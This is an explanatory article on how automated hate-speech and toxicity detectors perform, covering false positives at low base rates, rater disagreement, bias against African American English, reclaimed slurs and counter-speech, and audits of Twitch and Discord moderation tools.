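The *HateDay* results give a rough idea of how many more flags are wrong when a lower threshold is used to catch more hate. If a tool flagged the 1% of tweets with the highest scores, it would catch 20–40% of the hate in most languages and countries. If it flagged the top 10%, it would usually catch 70–90%. At the average base rate of 0.7%, about 14–28% of flags would be correct at the stricter setting and 5–6% at the looser one.

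These scores can still help moderators decide what to read first. In the 2026 audit, Tonneau and colleagues found about half of all hateful tweets in the top 3.2% of scores, so moderators who started there would find hate far faster than by reading at random. Automatically deleting those top-scoring tweets would be a bad idea, because more than nine in ten of them would not be hateful.

The right threshold depends on how bad each error is. If a score *p* is the probability that a text is racist, hiding the text is worthwhile when *p* is greater than *h* / (*h* + *m*), where *h* is the harm of hiding a harmless text and *m* is the harm of missing a racist one. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold should be 0.5. If wrongly hiding a text is nine times as bad as missing a racist one, it should be 0.9, and if missing one is four times as bad, it should be 0.2. An extension that blurs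 posts and lets the reader uncover them can reasonably use a lower threshold than a bot that bans people. The rule doesn't hold if the scores aren't accurate probabilities for the chat in question.

Many toxicity scores are meant to represent the share of raters who would call a comment toxic. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues set their extension to hide everything that scored above 0.3. If the score is accurate, about three raters in ten would call a comment just above this threshold toxic. Someone who counts a comment as toxic only when most raters agree would call every hidden comment that scored below 0.5 a false positive, even if the model predicted the raters' judgments perfectly.

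The extension hid 7% of the posts, comments and replies that its users would have seen on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. That is about 24 times the share of tweets that were hateful in the 2026 audit. The comparison is loose because the figures come from different feeds, but it suggests that very little of what a toxicity filter hides at this setting is hate speech, let alone racism. The setting was fine for an experiment about toxicity, but it would be a poor default for an extension that people install to avoid racists.

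### When the raters disagree

All these figures are calculated as if the test labels were correct. Usually several people label each text and the majority label is used, so a comment that six of ten raters call toxic is labelled "toxic", and the results don't show that the other four disagreed.

*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) separated real differences of opinion from slips in a Jigsaw dataset of 1.8 million comments, each rated by at least four people. This was possible because raters had sometimes judged the same comment twice. If each answer has a probability *p* of being a slip, two answers from the same person will differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). On comments that split the raters roughly six to four, people contradicted themselves 29% of the time, so *p* was about 18%. For a comment with six "toxic" votes and four "not toxic", this leaves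 54% of the votes as settled opinions that it is toxic, 28% as settled opinions that it isn't, and 18% as slips. About a third of the settled opinions go against the majority.

They then compared a popular toxicity model with the settled opinion of each rater:

| | Against majority labels | Against individual raters |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.973 | 0.726 |
| Recall | 0.827 | 0.499 |
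| Precision | 0.527 | 0.514 |

Recall fell so far because a comment now counts as partly missed if a minority found it toxic and the model didn't flag it. Precision hardly changed, but it was already poor. Some flags that were wrong by majority vote presumably now count as partly right because a minority agreed with them.

Even a model that always matched the majority would have a precision of only 0.774 against individual raters, so nearly a quarter of the settled opinions about its flags would be that the comment was fine. Its area under the curve would be about 0.73, hardly better than the real model's. On a task where people mostly agree, such as deciding which meaning of a word a sentence uses, such a model would be 99.7% accurate. Mitchell Gordon told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that "almost perfect scores" lead some people to treat toxicity models as a black box.

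The model in that test is long out of date, but the ceiling comes from disagreement among the raters, so a better model can't raise it as long as everyone gets the same decision. More recent labels show a similar problem. The three annotators in *HateDay* agreed on 93.4% of tweets, but nearly all tweets are plainly harmless and so easy to agree on. In the 2026 audit's set of 423 tweets that at least one annotator had called hateful, all three had done so for only 103. Disagreement over reclaimed slurs is a particularly hard case.

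### When the models disagree

People who switch detectors will also see different posts disappear. Gomez and colleagues showed that this can happen even when the detectors are almost identical. They trained the same toxicity model 40 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, a number that affects things like the order of the training examples. They kept the 35 versions with similarly low error rates. For 34% of the test texts, at least two of these versions gave opposite answers. With a second model, trained on Jigsaw's data, the figure was 24% among 16 versions.

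These percentages overstate what one user would notice, because comparing more versions makes it more likely that some pair will disagree. On average, two versions of the first model disagreed on about 8% of texts, and two versions of the second on about 7%. That is still a lot for versions with no meaningful difference between them. An extension that updates its model in the background could therefore start hiding a different set of harmless posts, even if the new version is exactly as accurate as the old one.

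The models disagreed on some texts that all the human raters had judged the same way, so they weren't merely reproducing human disagreement. On average, though, the models disagreed more on texts where the raters also disagreed.

Detectors from different companies vary more. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) tested seven systems on 1.3 million artificial sentences, most of which attached a hateful phrase to one of 125 groups. The average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 with Perspective to 0.943 with Mistral's moderation service, though part of this gap is due to the systems using different scales.

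Differences in scale can't explain all of the disagreement, because the gaps between systems depended on the target. Scores ranged from 0.417 to 0.943 for sentences about "woke people", but only from 0.81 to 1 for sentences with the most severe slur against Black people. The systems were more consistent about race than about education, class or hobbies, so they probably disagree less about racist attacks than they do overall, at least when the attack is blatant.

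The seven systems also disagreed about harmless sentences. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, where the two researchers work, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service treated a slur as harmful even in a sentence calling the group "great people", while other systems seemed to rely on the overall sentiment. All seven systems are now old, and the test sentences are much cruder than most real posts.

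### Do newer models solve the problem?

Most of these numbers come from classifiers that may understand context much less well than language models do. *xList-Hate* (2026) concludes from earlier research that language models are more sensitive to context and cope better with unfamiliar datasets, though it adds that they often disagree markedly about the same text. Model size also helps. When Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025) added hints about a speaker's ethnicity to a text in *Who Speaks Matters*, larger models were less likely to change their classification.

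The 2026 audit also tested OpenAI's large language model GPT-5.1 on its representative tweets. The prompt included a definition of hate speech and an instruction not to count posts that were merely offensive, political or profane. GPT-5.1 caught a large share of the hateful tweets, but its precision was very low. It gave a yes or no rather than a score, so nobody could raise a threshold to make it flag fewer tweets.

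OpenAI has released better models since, and the newest would probably beat GPT-5.1 on the audit's tweets, perhaps by a lot. But good benchmark scores can't show how precise they would be on a feed where one post in 300 is hateful.

Detectors would need to produce fewer false positives. Suppose a new model kept a recall of 90% and cut the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1%. With 10 racist posts in 1,000, about 90% of its flags would be right, which is good enough for many uses. In a friendly chat with 1 racist message in 1,000, slightly more than half would still be wrong. But the detector would make only about one false accusation per 1,000 messages, and readers who can uncover a hidden message with a click might not mind.

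## Whose harmless speech is flagged most often, and why?

A false positive rate is an average, and detectors wrongly flag some people's messages more often than others'. Suppose a chat has 1,000 harmless messages, 900 of them from people whose writing resembles the detector's training data. If the false positive rate is 0.5% for those 900 messages and 5.5% for the other 100, the overall rate is 1%. That might look tolerable, but people in the smaller group have their harmless messages flagged 11 times as often.

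Detectors are especially likely to flag harmless text that mentions minority groups, is written in African American English, uses reclaimed slurs, or responds to racism or describes an experience of it. Most of the research measures toxicity or hate speech in general, not racism alone.

### Words for groups

A classifier learns which words tend to come with which labels. People who hate Muslims mention Muslims a lot, while everyone else mostly talks about other things. If the training data contains few neutral sentences with the word "Muslim", a classifier can do well in training by treating the word as a sign of hate. It will then wrongly flag harmless posts by Muslims who mention their own religion.

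In 2018, Dixon, Li and colleagues showed in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* how imbalances in training data can cause this kind of error. They worked at Jigsaw, the maker of Perspective API, and used toxicity labels on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. They also built a test of 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic, from templates with a gap for an identity word. Since the rest of the sentence stays the same, any difference in score must come from that word.

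Later researchers found that deleting identity words from the training data didn't lower the false positive rate for comments about gay people, presumably because the surrounding words carried similar information. A subtler method, which drops words from the examples during training, cut that rate by more than 60%.

The problem was well known by the time Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, audited five commercial moderation services. (This is a separate study from *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*.) Between March and August 2024 they sent the services about five million queries, using four datasets in which half the texts were hateful. These are the false positive rates on three of them:

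| Service | Civil Comments (long comments) | HateXplain (short posts) | SBIC (posts with implied prejudice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 44.2% | 12.9% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 76.8% | 50.3% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 61.2% | 32.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 41.1% | 9.0% |
| Perspective API | 3.3% | 42.3% | 21.8% |

The false positive rates in the middle column would make a chat unworkable. Ordinary conversation should produce far fewer, though, because researchers build these datasets around hate speech, and even the harmless texts are often about minority groups. Some errors also came from badly chosen thresholds, since the services were generally better at ranking texts than at classifying them.

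Google's service had the worst results for some groups. In the fourth dataset, ToxiGen, whose sentences are mostly machine-written, it flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people. Only 200 were hateful, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

Hartmann and colleagues then repeated the template test on the commercial services. They replaced words for minorities with words for the corresponding majority, such as "gay" with "straight", in about 25,700 of the template sentences and 9,190 real ones. Most minority words raised the score. The word "gay" raised it by 0.24 on average, enough to push a harmless sentence over many thresholds. The label "LGBTQ+" raised it by only 0.05, presumably because "gay" appeared as an insult far more often in the services' training data.

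The effect was much smaller for race. Words for Black people raised scores only slightly, and words for Latino people usually scored lower than their white equivalents. Amazon's service had its largest effects for Muslims and Jews. The best-known evidence about identity words mostly concerns sexuality and religion, so applying it to race would exaggerate the problem. Yet the services wrongly flagged a lot of harmless text about Black people in the original datasets. Something other than the word "Black" must cause many of those mistakes, and dialect and reclaimed slurs are likely candidates.

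To find out which words drove the errors, the auditors applied SHAP to the texts that the services had misclassified. SHAP masks words in different combinations and measures how the score changes. Of the 50 groups of words that contributed most to Google's errors, 26 were identity words. A classifier could learn to make such errors from the datasets. In HateXplain, 85% of the sentences containing neutral words for minorities were labeled "hate speech", so a classifier trained on those sentences could be right 85% of the time by flagging every one.

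Two of the auditors also read 928 false positives and judged what had gone wrong in each. In 27% of Microsoft's false positives and 6% of Perspective's, the sentence was neutral and only the identity word seemed to have triggered the flag. Descriptive statements, which report something about a group without attacking it, made up between 9% and 35%, depending on the service. In 2–13% of cases, the two auditors thought the text was hateful and the dataset had mislabeled it. These percentages are shares of each service's false positives, so they depend on what the datasets contain and don't measure how likely such a sentence is to be flagged.

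Detectors can flag factual descriptions even when the text isn't about a minority. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (2024) describes an earlier audit in which OpenAI's moderation system flagged many of 3,309 generated synopses for 100 American television shows, including some for PG-rated shows.

A threshold can turn a difference in scores into different treatment. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) reports a test of toxic-bert, an open toxicity model that its makers now recommend replacing with Detoxify. The model gave the sentence "That Christian guy is pointing a gun at that lady" a score of 0.68, and 0.90 when "Muslim" replaced "Christian". An extension with a threshold of 0.8 would show the first sentence and hide the second.

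People also mention groups when they talk about themselves. Rebecca Dorn, a researcher at the University of Southern California, found that moderation algorithms often rate non-binary users' posts as more toxic even when the posts are harmless (USC Viterbi, *Flagged for Being Queer*, 2024).

### African American English

Detectors often give higher scores to writing in African American English, a dialect with its own vocabulary and grammar that many Black Americans speak. This is partly because many of the people who label training data don't know the dialect well. "She at the library studying", for instance, leaves out "is" by a regular rule of the dialect.

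In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) showed tweets to paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The workers called 55% of the tweets offensive when they saw only the text, but 44% when they also learned the writer's dialect and race, according to a report by the Allen School (2019). They said that only 33% of the tweets offended them personally, so many of the "offensive" labels must have been guesses about how other people would react.

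The experiment doesn't show that 44% is the correct figure. Workers who know that a writer is Black may recognise harmless slang, or they may become reluctant to criticise. Either way, a developer who collects labels without this information will get more "offensive" labels for the same tweets. Sap and colleagues found that models trained on existing datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if the tweets were in African American English or came from people who identified as African American.

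In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained a classifier on each of five collections of labelled tweets, then compared how the classifiers handled tweets in African American and Standard American English. All five tended to flag the tweets in African American English more often. Davidson and an earlier team had built one of the five collections themselves, using terms from Hatebase.

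African American English may also be scarce in training data. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* cites earlier work showing that common language identification tools are more likely to mistake the dialect for a foreign language. If a developer uses such a tool to keep only English posts, it will remove some harmless examples of the dialect before anyone can label them.

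Gobo, an early filter for social media feeds, had a rudeness setting that relied on Perspective. MIT Center for Civic Media's *Filtering Rudeness on Social Media* describes two friendly posts that Gobo rated "very rude". One used "queen" to celebrate a woman, and the other used "betta do it sis" to encourage a friend who was doing well.

Ghimire's test is more recent but used an old model. He ran toxic-bert on 10,000 tweets in each variety of English and compared the average scores:

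| Score | African American English | Standard American English |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.279 | 0.148 |
| Obscenity | 0.186 | 0.077 |
| Insult | 0.117 | 0.043 |
| Identity hate | 0.046 | 0.005 |

The average toxicity score was nearly twice as high for tweets in African American English, and the average identity hate score was nearly nine times as high. But half of these tweets scored below about 0.05 for toxicity, and a minority with very high scores pulled up the average. A filter would therefore let through most posts by most users of the dialect and occasionally hide one for no apparent reason.

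Ghimire also reports that the false positive rate was higher for African American English at every threshold between the extremes. He calculated the rate by assuming that all 20,000 tweets were harmless, which can't be quite right. Some of the gap in toxicity could reflect more swearing in one set of tweets. A separate model had classified the tweets by dialect, and Ghimire kept only those classified with more than 80% confidence. These were probably the tweets least like Standard English. Many Black Americans mix the two dialects when they write, so the gap is likely to be smaller for an average Black user.

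A better test would compare sentences that differ only in dialect, such as "She is at the library studying" and the same sentence without "is". Ghimire's demonstration tool includes such pairs, but his published averages come from unrelated tweets. Larger language models may do better. Malik and colleagues found that they were less likely to change a classification when a text hinted at the speaker's ethnicity, though such a hint is not the same as a whole message in dialect.

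### Reclaimed slurs

Reclaimed slurs are a harder problem because even someone fluent in the dialect may need to know who the writer is to tell what the writer meant.

Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked members of the targeted groups to judge such posts. The researchers chose 300 posts from Twitter and existing research datasets, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word for gay men and the b-word for women. Six people judged the n-word posts, six the f-word posts and nine the b-word posts.

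The annotators answered seven questions about each post, including whether the use was derogatory and whom the slur was directed at. Assuming the writer belonged to the group, they also judged whether the slur expressed pride, expressed camaraderie, or wasn't reclaimed at all. They then said whether they would want a moderation model to report the post if the writer belonged to the group, and whether they would if the writer didn't.

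They agreed remarkably little. The usual measure for several annotators is Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

Alpha is 1 if people always agree, 0 if they agree only as often as chance would produce, and negative if they agree less often than that. Researchers consider 0.80 high. If half of all answers are "yes" and half are "no", two answers picked at random differ 50% of the time. An alpha of 0.06 would then mean that two people judging the same post differ 47% of the time.

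| | N-word | F-word | B-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average alpha over the seven questions | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Alpha for "reclaimed or not" | −0.025 | 0.096 | 0.211 |
| Alpha for "derogatory or not" | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.33 |

Alpha can be low even when annotators mostly agree. If 90% of answers are "yes", random pairs of answers match 82% of the time, so annotators could agree on four posts in five and still get an alpha near zero. That might explain the alpha of −0.06 for whether to report an n-word post by an outsider, since most people may have said yes. It doesn't explain the low alpha for whether a use is reclaimed, because all the annotators agreed on only 11–13% of posts even after the researchers merged pride and camaraderie into one answer.

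Some of the disagreement came from missing context. Two annotators gave opposite labels to a tweet about women wanting "a lemonade moment" because one took it as a reference to Beyoncé and the other thought it was nonsense. Personal history also mattered. In interviews, one participant said other slurs had been more common where they grew up in Nigeria. A trans participant didn't regard the f-word as theirs to reclaim because they associated it with gay men who aren't trans.

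Chance and colleagues drew on seven interviews and 21 annotators, recruited through networks for people in AI research. This sample can't represent whole communities, and they don't claim it does. But even this fairly similar group disagreed, so hiring a few Black annotators won't give a developer a reliable answer about the n-word.

Perspective in effect scored every use of the n-word as if the writer were not Black. For each post, the researchers measured the gap between Perspective's "identity attack" score and the share of annotators who wanted the post reported. For the n-word, the average gap was 0.14 when annotators supposed that the writer was not Black and 0.42 when they supposed that the writer was. All 100 n-word posts scored at least 0.40, including ones in which people were talking about themselves and their friends. For the b-word, the corresponding gaps were 0.22 and 0.18,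 so Perspective's scores matched women's views of other women's posts fairly well.

Chance and Chang tested whether eight newer language models could tell reclaimed slurs from derogatory ones in the same 300 posts, with Perspective for comparison. Four were general models (GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat), and four were built for moderation (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Meta's LlamaGuard 3, Google's ShieldGemma, and WildGuard, from the research institute AI2). An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of the community annotators.

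They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which compares two sets of labels:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Across all three slurs, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. It was highest for the b-word and lowest for the n-word, on which Llama 3 scored best at 0.04 and almost every other system scored below zero. Systems built specially for moderation did not consistently do better or worse than the others.

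About 59% of the posts were labelled reclaimed by majority vote, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would be right about 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation did better, after receiving definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post. LlamaGuard 3 mostly put both reclaimed and derogatory posts in its "hate" category, although its policy defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanises people.

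Users can edit ShieldGemma's policy, so Chance and Chang added a statement that reclaimed language was not a violation. The model's F1 score for finding reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest improvement in the study. But its estimated probability of a violation fell for derogatory posts too, by an average of 0.06, compared with 0.13 for reclaimed ones. Chance and Chang conclude that the model became more lenient without getting better at telling the two apart, though the larger fall for reclaimed posts suggests that the statement may have helped a little. An F1 score of 0.64 is still poor, because a program that always answered "reclaimed" would score about 0.74, with a precision of 0.59 and a recall of 1.

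Extra definitions improved GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2 but made Llama 3 and WildChat worse. LlamaGuard 3 and WildGuard couldn't use them, because their criteria are fixed in training.

The data don't fully support Chance and Chang's argument that moderation systems understand the language of Black communities least, because the annotators also agreed least about reclaimed uses of the n-word. Their alpha was −0.025, so the majority label for an n-word post may depend more on which six people judged it than on the post itself. Even a perfect model would get a kappa near zero against such labels. The three slurs rank in the same order for agreement among people as for agreement between people and machines, which is what unreliable labels would produce.

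WildGuard flagged practically all the posts, so its result doesn't depend on which ones the majority called reclaimed. Perspective's minimum score of 0.40 doesn't depend on those labels either. Both tools react to the n-word and take little account of the rest of the sentence. This was a somewhat unfair test of WildGuard, which AI2 built to judge requests to chatbots, not social media posts. Using it as a chat filter would be a mistake, but the result isn't evidence that it fails at its intended job.

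With only 100 posts per slur, small differences between systems mean little. The models are also old. GPT-4o, which had the highest F1 score of the general models, came out in May 2024, and OpenAI has since released several much stronger ones. One of them, GPT-6 Sol, scored almost perfectly on HateCheck in the comparison by Paschalides and colleagues. HateCheck includes reclaimed slurs and counter-speech, so current models probably handle the simple cases well. But these are only two of the many kinds of test in HateCheck, and a model could score well overall while still making errors on either. On real posts with reclaimed slurs, a better model would still lack information about the writer.

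### Counter-speech and accounts of racism

People who object to a racist remark often repeat it, and people who describe being the target of racism have to mention race and an insult, and perhaps quote a slur. A detector that adds up the signs of hate in a text will give both a high score, and the few words that show the writer's disapproval may hardly change it.

Mihaljević and Steffen (2023), in *How toxic is antisemitism?*, used Perspective to score 3,642 German posts from Telegram and Twitter. About 19% expressed antisemitism or discussed it. Among these, posts criticising antisemitism had higher median scores for toxicity, severe toxicity, insults and identity attacks than posts endorsing it. The threat score was the only exception. They also compared two short texts on a similar topic. The one criticising antisemitism scored above 0.9 for identity attack, while every score for the antisemitic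 one was below about 0.2.

Part of this difference may come from where the posts appeared. Over 70% of the relevant tweets criticized antisemitism, while almost 95% of the relevant Telegram messages were antisemitic, and the tweets scored higher overall. Many of the critical tweets attacked people who compared pandemic rules to the Nazi persecution of Jews, so they mentioned Nazis and the Holocaust and were probably angry. Whatever the reason for the difference, a tool that hides posts by their scores would treat critics of antisemitism worse. Hiding an angry rebuttal is a false positive for a bias detector, though it might be correct for a toxicity filter.

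Counter-speech made up 6% to 9% of the false positives that Hartmann's team read for each commercial service. The services couldn't reliably distinguish quoting hate from expressing it, even though researchers had been reporting the problem for years.

First-hand accounts of racism are also flagged often. Researchers ran real posts from a neighbourhood social media platform through five moderation algorithms from major online platforms, including the most recent large language models at the time. The algorithms disproportionately flagged posts in which people described being the target of racism. Human users did the same, so a better algorithm wouldn't fix the whole problem.

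The researchers then ran an experiment in which Black Americans saw such posts being suppressed. Seeing this made participants think worse of the community and of their own place in it. False positives can therefore affect people even when, as in this experiment, nobody has removed anything they wrote.

In the third part of the work, the researchers tested a remedy by reframing the community guidelines. People on both the political left and right became less likely to silence accounts of racism. This is encouraging because guidelines are easy to change, but a classifier that doesn't use them would keep flagging the same posts.

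Black users had complained about this long before. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2020) reports that people called the risk of losing a post or an account for talking about race "Facebooking while Black". One of its 2019 examples began with a discussion of the actor Liam Neeson, who was going on television to insist that he wasn't racist. Facebook's policies against hateful language ended up blocking conversations about racism.

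### What the same tools miss

A detector that relies on slurs and the names of groups will miss racist text that contains neither. One sentence in the ToxiGen dataset claims that a person's worth depends on the amount of melanin in their skin, but it names no race and contains no rude words. Perspective flagged only 1.2% of ToxiGen's harmless texts, but it missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. Microsoft's service missed 63.9% of the hateful texts and Amazon's missed 51.9%. Google's missed only 35.5%, but it also flagged 39.1% of the harmless texts.

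Hartmann's team read 1,086 of the hateful texts that the services had missed. Implicit hate accounted for 19% to 28% of each service's misses. In other missed texts, a positive word such as "lucky" or "health" lowered the score, or the writer used an unfamiliar name for the targeted group. Amazon's service did badly on texts with such names, which made up 15% of its misses.

Antisemites often write about a secret financial elite, or a famous banking family, without mentioning Jews. Mihaljević and Steffen compared such coded posts with explicit ones. The median identity attack score was 0.83 for explicit posts and 0.53 for coded ones, and the median severe toxicity score was 0.56 for explicit posts and 0.29 for coded ones. Replacing explicit references in antisemitic texts with common codes could lower the scores substantially.

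Labels are probably part of the cause here, as they are for African American English. Mihaljević and Steffen found a comment in Jigsaw's training data that used old antisemitic imagery to attack "zionists". The 54 people who rated it gave it an average toxicity of only 0.33, perhaps because many didn't recognise the imagery. A model trained on such labels can learn to miss coded insults, just as it can learn from raters who don't know a dialect to see insults that aren't there.

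Lowering the threshold would catch more coded antisemitism. It would also hide more posts that criticise antisemitism, because those tend to score higher than the antisemitic ones.

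## What happens when a chat application acts on the flags?

Someone who installs a browser extension can choose how strict it is and uninstall it if it hides too much. In a chat, one person usually makes that choice for everyone. The streamer sets the filter on Twitch, and the people who manage a server set it on Discord. Discord tells moderators that they determine what a harmful message is. A member who dislikes their choice can complain or leave.

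Chat messages are also harder to score than most posts. Many are only a few words long, so a classifier has little text to analyze. "Kill him" is a normal instruction in a shooting game, and friends may greet each other with an insult that began as a joke months ago.

Moderators can't read every message before it appears. Tubefilter's *Twitch recaps top trends from the 900 million hours of watch time* (2025) reports that Twitch users sent 45 billion chat messages in 2025, or more than 1,400 a second. Twitch (2022) reported that AutoMod, channels' own lists of blocked terms and similar settings withheld 75.7 million messages in the first half of 2022. Moderators removed another 21.3 million by hand.

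The speed of chat also makes mistakes harder to repair. If a moderator takes an hour to restore a joke about a missed shot, the match is over and the joke is no longer worth reading, whereas a comment on a news article still would be.

### What Twitch's AutoMod stops

Over 80% of Twitch channels use AutoMod, according to Digiday's *As platform moderation standards vary, creators eye Twitch as a safe haven*. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough outside test of AutoMod, run in December 2024 and January 2025.

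The auditors opened Twitch channels that only they could see, so that no viewer would see the hateful messages. They turned on AutoMod's four filters for discrimination and set them to the strictest level. One bot posted more than 107,000 comments from four datasets, a second recorded which of them appeared in the chat, and a third received a notification from Twitch whenever AutoMod held one. Twitch kept banning the bots, so the team needed at least 30 accounts.

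Some messages reached neither the chat nor AutoMod's queue. Most of these contained certain slurs, and the auditors concluded that Twitch removes such messages before AutoMod processes them, which they call pre-filtering.

| Dataset | Hateful messages stopped | Harmless messages stopped |
|---|---|---|
| SBIC (social media posts) | 19% | 9% |
| DynaHate (texts that people wrote to fool detectors) | 41% | 41% |
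| ToxiGen (machine-written, mostly without slurs) | 7% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus (tweets with implied hate) | 6% | 3% |
| Overall | 22% | 16% |

On DynaHate, AutoMod stopped the same share of harmless messages as hateful ones, so a flag did not indicate whether a message was hateful. The SBIC posts are closer to what people really write. For that dataset, the auditors counted a post as hateful only if every annotator found it offensive, and counted the rest as harmless. Some of the 9% may therefore be posts that most annotators found offensive.

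When the auditors turned on only the filter for race, ethnicity and religion, it caught 12.3% of the hateful messages in that category, which covers racism and hatred of Muslims and Jews. The audit's introduction calls this the lowest rate of the four filters, but the detailed results give a lower rate, 10.6%, for disability.

Choosing a stricter AutoMod level makes almost no difference to how much hate without slurs a streamer catches. On the Implicit Hate Corpus, AutoMod caught 5.3% of hateful messages at the most lenient level above "off" and 6.4% at the strictest.

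### How reliance on slurs causes both errors

Shukla and colleagues took 110 hateful, slur-free posts that Twitch's AutoMod had missed and replaced the name of each targeted group with a slur for that group. AutoMod then stopped all 110. This was the right decision, but the posts had been just as hostile without the slurs. In a broader check, a language model found no swear words in about 90% of the hateful messages that AutoMod had missed, but found them in nearly 73% of the harmless DynaHate messages that it had stopped.

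Twitch's guidelines allow some sensitive words when someone clearly uses them in an empowering or affectionate way. To test whether AutoMod does too, the auditors chose 20 phrases that are sensitive but aren't slurs. They had GPT-4o write positive, educational or neutral sentences around them, such as "All LGBTQ people should live freely and authentically in their own way". AutoMod stopped 89.5% of these sentences at its middle level and 98.5% at the strictest.

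The auditors asked for ten sentences per phrase, and if AutoMod reacts to the phrase alone, all ten will get the same result. If it blocked 18 of the 20 phrases in every sentence, the rate would be 90%, close to the reported 89.5%. That is good evidence that the rest of the sentence has little effect on AutoMod's decision. It doesn't show that AutoMod blocks nine in ten harmless messages in a real channel, or even nine in ten messages about minorities.

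Streamers can correct some of this by allowing certain words to bypass AutoMod's filters on Twitch. But those words are then allowed for everyone, including people who use them as abuse.

Pre-filtering mistakes are harder to correct because the blocked messages never enter AutoMod's queue, so the streamer's moderators apparently have no chance to release them. Pre-filtering often catches the n-word, which helps protect Black users. With the race filter off, it accounted for 37.4% of the hateful messages about Black people that Twitch stopped in two of the datasets, compared with 8.6% of those about Muslims and 6.1% of those about Jews. But it would presumably also block a message from a Black viewer who uses the word with a friend.

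Word-based filters are also easiest to avoid for people who are trying to. When the auditors disguised sensitive words in simple ways, the share of messages that Twitch's AutoMod stopped fell from 100% to between 0% and 42%, depending on the method. The exception was the n-word, which AutoMod caught in almost every disguised version. Viewers who mean no harm have no reason to disguise their words, so they are more exposed to the filter than practised trolls are.

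### From test sentences to live chat

The audit used test sentences, and live chat would give different numbers. As with the tests of commercial moderation services, the share of harmless messages that AutoMod stopped, 16% overall, is almost certainly far higher than it would be in a channel about cooking or football. The share of hate that it caught could be too low, because people who flood a channel with abuse may well use more slurs than these datasets contain, and AutoMod is good at catching slurs. The auditors also did not test AutoMod's other filters, such as the ones for hostility and profanity. A streamer who turned those on would presumably stop more hate and more friendly swearing.

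The test channels had no moderators, so the auditors counted every held message as stopped. On a real channel, an attentive moderator can release a harmless message within seconds, but if nobody is watching the queue, the message doesn't appear in the chat.

Shukla and colleagues also tested whether the surrounding conversation affects how AutoMod scores a message. AutoMod stopped 35 of 100 hateful posts, and the same 35 when the auditors mixed in 100 harmless ones. They conclude that it scores each message alone. That is probably true, but the harmless posts were unrelated to the hateful ones, so even a detector that read the whole conversation would probably have stopped the same posts. A better test would put the same message in a friendly exchange and in a hostile one.

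Twitch has changed some of the controls since the audit. A new tool shows streamers whether their settings would allow, hold or block a phrase they type in, according to Gaming Careers' *Twitch Gets Smart About Moderation* (2025). A streamer could use it to find out, before a viewer does, that AutoMod holds a sentence about gay people, but would have to think of testing that sentence. In September 2025 Twitch also announced a post-stream page that lists every ban, time-out and deleted message and lets the streamer undo bans that seem too harsh (Gaming Careers' *Twitch Just Made Partnership Easier* (2025)). It's unclear whether Twitch has changed the classifier itself, so the audit's error rates may be out of date.

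Better classification was already possible then, and language models have improved a great deal since. The auditors gave seven language models Twitch's guidelines and asked them to judge a sample of the same messages, and the models generally did better than AutoMod. The largest had 70 billion parameters and might have been too slow or expensive for 1,400 messages a second, but the smallest had only 2 billion.

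Twitch also gives viewers a chat filter. On 200 posts from SBIC, it hid exactly the posts that AutoMod stopped at its strictest level. Viewers in a lenient channel can therefore make the chat stricter for themselves, but they can't use the filter to see messages that the streamer's settings have stopped.

### Discord's word lists

Discord's tool is also called AutoMod, but it looks for racist messages with word lists. This slur filter makes cruder mistakes than a good classifier, but they are more predictable because the filter always treats the same word the same way in a given server. Discord uses machine learning for its spam filter, which learns from messages that users have reported as spam.

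Moderators can't fully predict which messages Discord's ready-made word lists will block, because Discord keeps the lists secret to stop people from working around them. Moderators may learn that a word is on a list only when somebody's message fails to appear. The lists exist only in English. Moderators can exempt words from them and add their own rules in any language, with up to 1,000 terms per rule.

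When AutoMod blocks a message, the writer sees a private notice, and moderators can add an explanation of up to 150 characters. Moderators can set their own keyword rules to give the writer a time-out, which stops them from posting for a while, but they can't do this with the ready-made lists. This restriction seems wise because moderators can't see what is on those lists.

Discord also lets moderators exempt people with a particular role. Suppose a server for Black gamers gives its regular members a role exempt from the slur rule, so they can use a reclaimed slur but newcomers can't. The filter then has some information about the speaker, which the classifiers in most tests of reclaimed slurs lacked. This is a blunt solution, because somebody has to decide who deserves the role, and a regular can be hateful too. But it might work better than using a model to judge the text alone.

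AutoMod's exemption for administrators and anyone else with permission to manage the server is less helpful. They are the only people who can change the rules, but because AutoMod never blocks their own messages, they may not know how often it is wrong unless members complain or the moderators read the alerts.

AutoMod can also check usernames and nicknames. If one contains a blocked word, the member can't talk to anyone until they change it, even if the match is a false positive. People with unusual surnames would be at particular risk if moderators blocked short words and allowed loose matches.

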